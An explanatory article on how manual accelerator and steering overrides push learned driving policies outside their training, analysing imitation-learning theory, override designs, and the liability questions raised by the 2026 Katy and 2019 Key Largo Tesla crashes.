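# When a driver's manual input overrides a learned driving policy: safety and assurance

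## How a manual override can take a learned driving policy outside its training

A manual override is an input from a person, usually through a pedal or the steering wheel, that replaces or outweighs the command of a car's driving software. Suppose a delivery van blocks the only lane of a city street. The driver of an assisted car steers past the van with two tires on the sidewalk and then lets go of the wheel. The software now has to steer from a place where cars do not normally drive. Or suppose the driver wants to go faster and presses the accelerator. The software then keeps steering, but at a speed it did not set.

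The software in such a car is often a learned driving policy, a program that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. It is usually a neural network trained on driving data. Who is responsible for the car's driving depends on the level of automation, which the standards body SAE International grades from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 1 car helps with steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, but the driver remains fully responsible throughout, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions and asks the driver to take over when necessary, while Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a driver to step in. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a Level 2 system for both city streets and highways. Tesla's manual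 page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* tells owners, "You are driving Model S at all times."

### Learning to drive by imitation

The simplest way to make a driving policy is to copy a driver. Engineers record the sensor data and the driver's steering and pedal inputs at each instant, then adjust a neural network until its output for the recorded sensor data is close to what the driver did. This is called imitation learning, and its most basic form is behavior cloning. The recordings might include a lot of highway driving and many left turns but hardly any skids. The range of situations they cover, and how often each occurs, is the training distribution. A position, speed or scene that is rare or absent in it is an out-of-distribution state.

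Nearly the whole training distribution of one small project can be described. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy on about 3.3 hours of driving in two towns of the CARLA simulator. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, with a target speed of 18 mph and lane changes disabled. Each recording began at most a quarter of a meter to the side of its set starting point. About 89% of the training samples show straight driving, and 2% show any braking. On held-out samples from the same recordings, the network's steering differed from the expert's by an average of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1.

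That score is good, but it doesn't measure how the policy drives at 40 mph or with two wheels on a sidewalk, because the recordings behind it contain no such moments. Kieto makes the general point that low error on the expert's states is necessary for competent driving but not sufficient. Commercial developers have far more data, but it still covers some situations thinly. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world driving data as long-tailed, with too few examples of the rare events that matter most for safety.

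### How small errors compound

A cloned policy can leave its training distribution even when no human touches the controls. The car runs slightly wide, so the next camera image differs slightly from the recordings, and the next steering command is slightly worse. Let e be the policy's error rate per step on the states that the expert visited, let T be the number of steps, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T² × e, compared with about T × e if errors did not lead to further errors.

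At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the expected number of errors would be 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 if no error led to another. The bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36, which is 600 times as high.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the reasoning informally. The chance that the first error comes at step t is e(1−e)^(t−1). In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the full cost at each of the remaining T−t+1 steps. Multiplying that total by the chance of a first error at t, and summing over all t, gives an expected cost of about 18 for this minute, half of what the bound allows. In roughly 94 minutes out of 100 the policy makes no error, and in the other six it is lost for about thirty seconds on average.

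Quadratic growth depends on the policy staying "lost" after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some problems show this growth, but also show when it disappears. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most u × T × e, where e is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. If a mistake leads to at most two seconds of bad driving, u is 20, and the figure for the minute falls from 36 to 1.2.

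Later theoretical work has reached both more and less favorable conclusions than the 2010 result. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that behavior cloning can bring the growth down to linear by using a different measure of training error, the logarithmic loss. Their conditions include an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a single network for all steps that can in principle match that expert. In their tests with a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert.

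A steering angle is a continuous quantity, though, and a network will hardly ever reproduce it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for such actions, a simple, smooth policy's error in use can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. They identify three ways to avoid this, all of which robot builders already use: policies that output several actions at a time, policies that generate actions by diffusion (refining random noise step by step), and demonstrations that spread widely around the expert's usual path. T² × e therefore describes a risk of plain behavior cloning and doesn't predict how any particular car on sale will perform.

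### What an override changes

This mathematics describes a policy that drifts through its own errors, and a small e keeps that drift rare. A manual override can move the car from the middle of the lane to the sidewalk, or from 30 mph to 60, within a few seconds, however accurate the policy is. When that happens, the chance of leaving the expert's states at that step in the sum above is 1 instead of 1 in 10,000. The outcome then depends on how the policy drives in the new state, and we can't determine that from its error rate in ordinary driving.

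Because a human causes the jump, the car's motion can also conflict with the software's commands. During an accelerator override, the car gains speed even though the software may be commanding it to hold its speed or brake. Recordings of a single driver at the controls do not contain this combination. The human also usually has a reason for overriding, which the software cannot detect directly.

Drivers often have a good reason to override the system. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of FSD Beta, the forerunner of FSD (Supervised). Drivers stepped in because they expected the system to fail, or because it steered erratically, ran red lights or headed into adjacent traffic. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so their accounts are better evidence of why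 drivers intervene than of how often they do. When a car is about to run a red light, overriding the system is the safe choice, whatever state that leaves the software in.

An unusual state does not always make a policy fail. Despite its narrow training, Kieto's policy sometimes returned to its path after large deviations, though Kieto did not test this in a controlled experiment. Developers also train policies to handle difficult situations. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to a score for outcomes, in this case collisions and leaving the road. Failures in the hardest scenarios fell by over 38% compared with imitation alone. The policy can learn from the score even in states that no human demonstrated, as long as it reaches them in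 training.

### Three designs for an override

Carmakers treat the driver's input in three ways, sometimes within one car.

A manual input can switch the software off. In FSD (Supervised), pressing the brake, pressing the right scroll button or steering by hand disengages the system. This is a takeover, because the driver then has full control. The software does not drive in the state the input produces until the driver turns it on again.

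In a partial override, the driver takes over one control and the software keeps the others. Tesla does not list the accelerator among the inputs that cancel FSD (Supervised), and in the manual it suggests a light press to "assist the system" when the car handles a stop sign or traffic light badly. The driver then controls the speed while the software steers. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system for mapped roads, allows the reverse. According to GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025), a driver can steer around a pothole, and the system resumes steering afterwards. A light on the steering wheel is blue while the driver steers and green while the system does.

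In the blended design, known as shared control, the driver and the software steer at the same time. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* describes a system that stays active while the driver adjusts the steering. It is already available in China and due in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. J.D. Power recounts a test drive in which a Mercedes engineer turned the wheel to give an illegally parked vehicle more room, then relaxed his grip, and the car resumed control. This is close to the blocked-lane case described above, but without the sidewalk. From the driver's seat, it may be hard to tell a true blend, in which the software's command still reaches the wheels while the driver steers, from a brief steering override with automatic return.

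Drivers have trouble keeping track of what the software still controls after they step in. Being wrong about this is called mode confusion. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 licensed drivers to imagine stepping in while a partially automated (Level 2) car was driving, and to say who would then perform each task.

| Driver's action | Said the driver controls speed | Said the driver controls distance | Said the driver controls steering |
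|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87.4% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 47.1% | 93.9% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4% | 73.0% | 44.4% |

Respondents split almost evenly on whether the driver or the car controls speed after a steering override, and on which of them controls steering after an accelerator override. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people were mostly unaware that they were guessing. Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the manuals of nine brands and found that all nine kept speed and distance control running after the driver turned the wheel. About half of the respondents got this wrong. Only 284 of the 838 had ever used lane-keeping assistance, so the survey captures people's prior expectations better than the habits of experienced users. The brands also differ from one another, so a driver who correctly understands one car can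 be wrong about the next.

### Three moments of risk

The danger in a partial override begins while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. Doubling the speed quadruples the sideways grip needed to follow a given curve, so a path that the software could follow safely at 30 mph may be impossible at 60. In the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100% with FSD (Supervised) engaged, and the car was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street.

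Even in designs where an override switches the software off, the driver and the software can briefly act at the same time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars and reviewed 6,206 that happened during ordinary lane keeping or car following. Where the driver braked or steered, the driver's action began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. In 2,031 events the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the time left before a collision, at the current closing speed, fell to a lower point in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This is partly because of how the events were selected, since a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect. When drivers braked, the average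 low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Those figures describe the transfer of control from software to human. Handback, the return of control to the software, poses a different problem because the policy has to start from whatever position and speed the human leaves behind. GM tells drivers that when the wheel flashes blue, they should move to the center of the lane and hold the wheel steady until the light turns green, which puts the car back in a familiar state before the software steers. When an override ends with a relaxed grip or a lifted foot, there is no such step unless the carmaker builds one in. After a full disengagement of FSD (Supervised), the driver hands back control by pressing a button, which Tesla allows at any speed below 85 mph when the feature is available, on both residential streets and highways. In five of the nine brands in the inventory by Kim and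 colleagues, a long press of the accelerator switches off at least one of the assistance functions, so that function does not automatically resume when the driver releases the pedal.

The remaining risk arises later, if the carmaker adds a recording of the override to its training data. Such recordings can supply data the policy lacks, because they show a human acting in states that the policy reached by itself. The training method DAgger, from Ross and colleagues, relies on collecting expert actions in such states. But imitation learning treats the human's action as correct. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), a robotics study, states the assumption that expert demonstrations correspond to desirable states. A drive along the sidewalk or a pedal pressed by mistake violates that assumption, but the log records it in the same format as a skillful correction.

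Automatic selection of training scenes may make this worse. Xu and colleagues propose ranking scenes by a weighted sum of their danger, the model's uncertainty about them, and their distance from the existing data. An override onto a sidewalk would probably score high on all three. The formula rates only the scene, so someone still has to judge whether the policy should copy the driver's action.

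## The accelerator override in the Katy, Texas crash of 2026

At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a two-lane residential street in Katy, near Houston. The speed limit there is 30 mph, and the street ends at Blooming Park Lane, where through traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph, crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver had minor injuries. It was still daylight, and the road was dry.

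On July 15, the NTSB reported that data recovered from the car showed the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. These findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet named a probable cause. The affidavit supporting the driver's arrest gives a more detailed account. With his consent, Harris County investigators had downloaded the car's video and its records of steering, pedals and speed. The affidavit presents the prosecution's side, and press reports of it differ in places.

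### The minute before the crash

The driver, Michael Butler, was delivering food for DoorDash, and FSD (Supervised) had driven him between earlier stops without trouble. Video shows him finishing what was apparently his last delivery at about 8:02 p.m., according to the Houston television station KPRC (2026), so the events that follow took roughly a minute.

The car slowed almost to a stop, Butler pressed the accelerator, and the car rolled through a stop sign, according to court documents cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Butler controlled the speed while the software apparently kept steering, and he returned control of the speed to the software by easing off the pedal. This first override ended without incident. Moments later, the software signaled for a left turn onto Park Brush Lane and began to turn the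 wheel.

Butler pressed the accelerator again during the left turn. The steering wheel, which had started turning left, began turning right, according to court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. The car headed toward the end of the street instead of completing the turn. Butler steadily pressed the pedal harder until it reached the floor. The car reached 73 mph, struck a curb and left the ground before it hit the house. Investigators found no braking in the final minute, no stuck pedal, no floor mat in the way and no mechanical fault.

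There was no second handback. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as writing that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash".

Butler gave investigators a different account. He said he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and that he then "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Investigators instead point to searches on his phone from the weeks before the crash, including "Tesla fsd too timid".

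Those searches fit a common habit. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* explains that federal regulators made Tesla program full stops at stop signs, and that many owners press the accelerator to get through an empty intersection sooner. Drivers can also make the car go faster by changing its speed profile. Tesla's manual lists five profiles, from Sloth, which keeps below the speed limit, to Mad Max. In every profile the software still chooses the speed, using the posted limit and surrounding traffic, and can slow down for a turn. A driver who presses the accelerator sets the speed directly, and it may be too high for the turn the software is about to make.

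### Was the software still steering?

The word "override" leaves it unclear whether the software kept steering after the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla's Model S manual does not list the accelerator among the controls that cancel FSD (Supervised), so a driver who presses it should expect the software to keep steering. But the manual covers only a light press, and Tesla gives no pressure above which the software would stop steering. Those instructions also don't explain whether the software can still brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Tesla does state that an automatic emergency braking event switches FSD (Supervised) off. If emergency braking had activated near the end of the street, the software would have stopped steering at the same moment.

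Tesla's older Autopilot worked in a similar way. Evidence at the trial in Benavides, a Florida lawsuit over an earlier crash, showed that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's cruise control but left its steering and emergency braking on. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* cites that case to argue that calling the Katy system "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading, but acknowledges uncertainty about how FSD (Supervised) behaves.

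News reports have been less cautious. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, states in its headline that the car "was actually being steered by a human". Electrek takes nearly the opposite view, that the software steered until Butler cancelled its turn. The NTSB has not said who or what was steering at any point, and its finding about the accelerator concerns the car's speed.

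The best clue is the wheel's movement to the right, which has at least two explanations. Butler may have turned the wheel himself. According to the manual, that would have cancelled FSD (Supervised), so the final run would have been manual driving after a takeover. Alternatively, the software may have aborted the left turn because the car was going too fast for it, and straightened the wheel to follow the street. In that case, a learned policy was steering at highway speed between houses, a situation that must be very rare in any training data.

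The NTSB's wording fits the second explanation slightly better. The phrase "at the time of the crash" suggests that nothing had cancelled the system. But the NTSB wrote that the driver "had engaged" the system by then, which would also be true if it had disengaged a few seconds earlier. A record of how hard the driver turned the wheel, compared with the steering motor's commands, could show which explanation is correct.

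### What the tires allowed

The answer matters less for the last part of the run, because by then good steering could not have saved the car. Tire grip limits how hard a car can turn or brake. On dry pavement, a reasonable estimate of that limit is 0.8 g, or about 7.8 meters per second squared. At speed v, the tightest turn has a radius of v² / (0.8g), and the shortest stopping distance is half that, v² / (2 × 0.8g).

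| Speed | Tightest turn (radius) | Shortest stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6 m | 3 m |
| 30 mph | 23 m | 11 m |
| 45 mph | 52 m | 26 m |
| 60 mph | 92 m | 46 m |
| 70 mph | 125 m | 62 m |

These stopping distances leave out the time it takes a person or a computer to react. At 70 mph a car covers another 31 m in each second of delay.

If the two streets at the corner are each 8 m wide between the curbs and meet at a right angle, the gentlest curve a car 1.85 m wide (about the width of a Model 3) can take has a radius of about 22 m. To follow it, the car must use the oncoming lane, starting against the left curb, cutting close to the inside corner and finishing against the far curb. The tires can hold that curve at up to 29 mph. At 70 mph the car would need a radius more than five times as large.

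Pressing the accelerator makes the turn harder still, because tires use the same grip for gaining speed as for turning. If a car accelerates at 0.4 g, the sideways grip left over is the square root of 0.8² − 0.4², or about 0.69 g. The radius of the tightest turn at 70 mph then grows from 125 m to about 144 m.

Swerving around the house would not have been safe either. At 70 mph, a car turning as sharply as it can moves about 17 m sideways over the next 62 m. That might be enough to miss one house, but on a residential street the car could then hit the one next door or someone in the yard.

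A rough timeline shows when each option was no longer available. Reports of the final seconds disagree. FOX 26 Houston reported that the pedal took six seconds to reach the floor, while Electrek reported that it was on the floor for about six seconds. The timeline assumes that the car was going 15 mph when Butler pressed the pedal in the left turn, accelerated at a constant rate, and hit the house six seconds later at 73 mph. It would have travelled about 118 m in that time.

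A second and a half after the driver pressed the accelerator, the car would have been going 29 mph with just over 100 m to go. If it kept gaining speed from there, no steering could have taken it around the corner. Full braking could still have stopped it short of the house until about 4.5 seconds after the press, when the car would have been going 58 mph with 44 m left. For about three seconds, then, braking could have prevented the crash but steering alone could not. The real distances may differ, but the chance to steer clear would still have ended before the chance to brake, as long as the car had a long run-up to the corner.

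This problem differs from the one in imitation learning, where a policy steers badly because its training data didn't cover the situation. More training data could help a policy steer a fast car, but it could not enable the car to make a 22 m turn at 70 mph. If the software steers while the driver controls the speed, even a perfect policy can reach a point where every available path leads off the road unless the car slows down.

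### Should the car accept a floored accelerator?

Tesla has said publicly that the driver caused the crash. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that Butler's account "makes no sense", because FSD (Supervised) drives slowly through neighborhoods and this was a high-speed crash. Elluswamy then gave a pedal position and a speed that both match what the NTSB later published. The manual also supports Tesla's position, since it states that owners are driving at all times and can override the system whenever they are uncomfortable with it.

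There is also a good safety reason to let the accelerator pedal override the software. A driver may need full power to get out of the way of a truck, or to finish crossing a highway after misjudging a gap. The software also makes mistakes. Electrek, which has been critical of Tesla in this case, complains that FSD (Supervised) brakes for shadows and overpasses. If the software could cancel the driver's input whenever it detected an obstacle, a false detection could leave the car stranded in front of traffic even if the driver saw the danger and pressed the pedal.

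Critics ask why the driver's authority to override the software should extend to driving into a building. A commenter on an earlier Electrek article (2026) argued that the software could probably tell the car was heading for a wall at speed and should have stopped it.

The software in Katy probably had some of the information it needed. It was following a route, it had just prepared to turn off the street, and the view ahead was clear. A limiter could compare the distance to the end of the drivable road with the car's stopping distance and cut the power when the two are nearly equal, without having to recognize a house from far away. The two are rarely that close in normal driving, because the car needs only 11 m to stop from 30 mph and most drivers begin to slow for a junction well before that.

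Even a cruder limit, such as a fixed speed cap, would have helped. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car held to 45 mph would have hit the house with 62% less energy than one going 73 mph. However, a driver may occasionally need to exceed a fixed cap.

The critics' argument applies whether Butler meant to speed or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. A limiter would have protected a woman in her own home in either case, and Butler too in the second. If a driver stays unresponsive after repeated warnings, Tesla's software already sounds a continuous chime, turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop. But it can slow the car only while it controls the speed, and an unconscious driver's foot on the accelerator can override that control. There was also hardly any time for warnings in this crash.

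### Pedal misapplication

Pressing the accelerator when you mean to brake is called pedal misapplication. Electrek thinks that in Katy, Butler had his foot ready on the accelerator to hurry the car along, panicked, and pressed the wrong pedal.

The evidence is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. A driver who believes his foot is on the brake will press harder when the car fails to slow down. That would explain the steadily rising pressure, the untouched brake and the foot still down after the impact. But a driver who deliberately floored the accelerator and then froze could leave much the same record. Butler had also pressed the accelerator on purpose at the stop sign less than a minute earlier, and he has not said that he was trying to brake. The TechSpot report on the affidavit describes several manual presses in the neighborhood, "overriding the default FSD speed".

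Tesla has a feature meant for such mistakes, called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration in its owner's manuals. When the driver presses hard on the accelerator and the car detects an object directly in its path, the feature reduces the motor's power and in some cases applies the brakes. The manuals give the example of a car parked in front of a closed garage door. According to the manuals, it works only when the car is standing still or moving at less than about 10 mph.

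In 2022, Tesla said its cars were preventing about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had floored the accelerator by mistake. That number is four years old and covers a smaller fleet than today's. Because these crashes did not happen, the figure also depends on Tesla's judgment of what each driver intended and what the car would otherwise have hit.

The feature weakens the strongest version of Tesla's argument. When the car cuts power in front of a garage door, it overrides a driver's clear command because the command is probably a mistake. Tesla has therefore accepted that the accelerator should not always take priority. The remaining dispute is about the speeds and obstacle distances at which the software should intervene.

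The feature does not prove that the critics' proposal would work. Near a garage door, the decision is easy because the object is close, the car is barely moving, and a software error delays the driver by only a few seconds. On Rose Hollow Lane, the house was probably about 100 m away when the driver pressed the pedal, if the assumptions in the timeline hold. Every car approaching the end of such a street points at a house for a while, so an object straight ahead is not evidence of a mistake. The software would have had to predict from the speed, the pedal and the road layout that the driver was not going to stop, and then brake hard while he was pressing the accelerator. Braking hard by mistake at 50 mph with another car close behind could itself cause a crash.

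Still, the Katy case is one of the easier ones for a high-speed limiter. The road ended, the car was traveling at more than twice the speed limit, and there was no path around the obstacle. A limiter that acted only when all three conditions held would leave the driver free to accelerate out of danger on an open road. Tesla could estimate how often it would act wrongly by running it in customers' cars without letting it intervene, and recording each time it would have cut the power.

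There is no public evidence that Obstacle-Aware Acceleration acted in Katy. The NTSB does not mention it in its preliminary findings, nor do press accounts of the affidavit. The feature works only below 10 mph, so it may never have been available after the accelerator was pressed in the left turn. A strong intervention is also unlikely because the car kept accelerating until it reached 73 mph.

### The investigations and the lawsuits

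Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on July 1. In Texas the offense carries two to 20 years in prison and requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. If he pressed the accelerator to make the software hurry, the searches on his phone help the prosecution. If he was trying to brake, or was unconscious, prosecutors will find it much harder to show that he knowingly took a risk in the final seconds, although they could still point to how he had used the pedal earlier. By mid-July he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Covering Katy News gave his next court date as August 10.

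Avila's daughter and son-in-law had already sued Butler and Tesla in June for more than $1 million. They accuse Butler of negligence, and Tesla of gross negligence and failing to warn that its self-driving systems were defective, as Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports. Convicting Butler would not automatically defeat the claim against Tesla, since a civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as the jury in Benavides did.

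The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, has opened a special crash investigation. Condon counts it among 46 such investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology in a decade. The NTSB can't order recalls, but it intends to issue safety recommendations. Tesla and the county sheriff's office are parties to the NTSB's inquiry.

The family's lawyers are also seeking the "collision snapshot", a package of data that a Tesla sends to the company's servers after a serious crash. They told FOX 26 Houston that they want to analyze it themselves instead of relying on Tesla's description. If it includes second-by-second steering and braking commands from the software, it could show whether FSD (Supervised) was still steering after the left turn, and whether it was commanding the car to slow down while Butler's foot was on the accelerator.

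## The Key Largo crash and how a jury divided responsibility

An earlier Tesla crash has produced much of the kind of evidence still missing in Katy. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road that ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching down for it. The car went straight through the intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

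McGee was using Autopilot, which in 2019 combined cruise control with automatic lane centering, an older design than today's end-to-end learned policies. The case is therefore relevant to who is responsible after an override, but it is little help in predicting how a learned policy behaves during one.

### What the pedal changed

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial by Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who handled the case, describes the car's data. Away from highways, Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, but never beyond 20% of its travel, a much lighter press than the one in Katy. The override was partial because McGee controlled the speed while Autopilot kept steering. If he had released the pedal, cruise control would have resumed at its set speed.

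About 66 seconds and roughly a mile before the impact, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, as it did whenever a driver had overridden cruise control for six seconds. According to the facts Bloom treated as undisputed, McGee then received no further alert until Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact. After the trial, Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The two accounts cover slightly different periods, which may explain part of the difference.

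The pedal's effect on automatic emergency braking was less clear. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled the system, but Marquette Law School's later article on the Katy crash describes trial evidence that the system stayed on. Neither the automatic braking nor the forward collision warning activated, although both could work at up to 90 mph. Alan Moore, a crash reconstruction expert for the victims' side, said the likely reasons were the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting, visual noise, missing lane information and the car's speed, and he did not include the pedal.

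Cruise control would probably not have prevented the crash either, because Autopilot did not stop for stop signs in 2019. Without the override, the car might well have gone through the intersection at 45 mph instead of 62. It would still have left the road, but with 47% less kinetic energy, which could have made a great difference to the people beside the Tahoe.

The car had detected the stop sign from 61 m away, as well as the end of the drivable road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. In Tesla's reconstruction, the Tahoe was about 42 m beyond the sign, so the car was then about 103 m from the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds away at 62 mph. With the tire grip assumed for Katy, the car could have stopped in 49 m, so emergency braking would have stopped it before the Tahoe if it had begun within just under two seconds. When Autopilot shut off, the car was about 46 m from the Tahoe, and even immediate braking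 could not have stopped it in time.

Tesla says the detections came from "shadow mode", software that collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. At those distances, a car could physically have stopped, but the two sides disputed at trial whether a carmaker could have sold a reliable system in 2019 that would have done so.

### "Telling it to go"

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla. The claims that reached the jury were for defective design and failure to warn under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for an unsafe product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Under one Florida test, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in any other way the maker could foresee. Under another, the design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have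 reduced the danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee had driven through the intersection dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped at the sign only because he braked. He also admitted that watching the road was his job, and he had received a message from the car that cruise control would not brake. On this view, the crash was an ordinary case of reckless driving that happened while Autopilot was on, and McGee was its sole cause.

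Tesla also argued that emergency braking in 2019 was designed for the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, while the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. It said a system that braked for everything outside the lane would brake by mistake more often. Tesla's expert ran night tests with a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo, and Tesla told the court that none of the top-rated cars it tested could have avoided the crash. The victims' lawyers objected that the expert had left the test cars' driving assistance off. Bloom let the jury see the night tests, but not a set of daytime tests at 25 mph.

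In the appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that people who are steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take control back from them. This is a good point about a driver who is looking at the road, but it is less convincing about McGee, who had one hand on the wheel while the software was still centering the car in its lane. His light press on the accelerator was a request to go faster than 45 mph, and reading it as an instruction to drive through a stop sign requires a further inference.

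### Drivers who press the pedal and trust the car

The victims' side argued that Tesla should have expected someone like McGee. Pressing the accelerator was a normal way to use Autopilot, which Tesla had designed to keep steering while the driver did so. McGee testified that he thought the car "would stop" for a parked car. He also said he knew it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, but a driver can know that and still expect the car to stop for a parked SUV.

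Tesla also had records of McGee's driving. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He could clear a strikeout by shifting into Park and back into Drive, and he took two and a half minutes on average to get Autopilot back. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

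The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let the driver use it on Card Sound Road. After a 2016 crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. GM was already doing this with Super Cruise. Tesla replied that Super Cruise was hands-free and so needed tighter limits, and that more than 70 other models with driver assistance had no such restriction.

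None of this requires a car to brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, or suspended McGee's access to it for a week after a strikeout, the accelerator would have worked as before. The argument is that McGee would then have been steering for himself and more likely to look up.

The weak part of the argument is proving that McGee would have acted differently. Drivers without Autopilot also reach for their phones, and some have run the same stop sign. The victims' two main experts conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway. Moore answered that manual steering demands more attention, and that a driver so keen to use Autopilot would have behaved better to avoid losing it for a week. Tesla has since introduced a weeklong suspension, which Bloom considered a serious problem for the company's argument that no evidence showed such a policy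 would change behavior.

### Does an override break the chain?

A defendant can escape liability if somebody else's act was the only legal cause of the harm. Before trial, Tesla asked Bloom to rule that McGee's driving was such an act, but she refused. She found enough evidence for a jury to call Autopilot's defects a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025). McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

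This seems right for a partial override. Most respondents in the survey by Kim and colleagues knew that drivers who press the accelerator also take over control of the distance to the car ahead, so Tesla could fairly say that most people understand this. But about a quarter did not, and a manufacturer that sells to hundreds of thousands of people should plan for them too, especially when their mistake can kill a bystander. The survey is only a rough guide to what drivers believed in 2019.

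Tesla would have had a stronger case if pressing the pedal had switched Autopilot off completely and the car had clearly signaled this. McGee would then have had to steer, and would have had less reason to think the car would protect him. The driver's share of the blame should also grow with the force and clarity of the override. A driver who floors the pedal while watching the road has more clearly chosen to override the system than one who holds it at 20% while looking for a phone.

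### The verdict and the arithmetic

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Singleton Schreiber, a law firm for the victims' side, puts the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and it does not have to pay McGee's share of about $86.4 million. McGee had already settled a separate suit, according to Fortune (2025).

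The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish, and Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Because they make up 82% of what Tesla owes, the total is a poor measure of how the jury divided the blame for the crash.

That part of the award is also the most vulnerable. Michigan Public (2025) describes a pre-trial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla calculates a lower cap from its own share of the compensatory damages, while the plaintiffs use the full $129 million. Their cap of $387 million would not reduce the award. Tesla also argues that Florida law sets the lower cap, that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, and that it should owe no punitive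 damages.

| Outcome, if Tesla remains 33% liable | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
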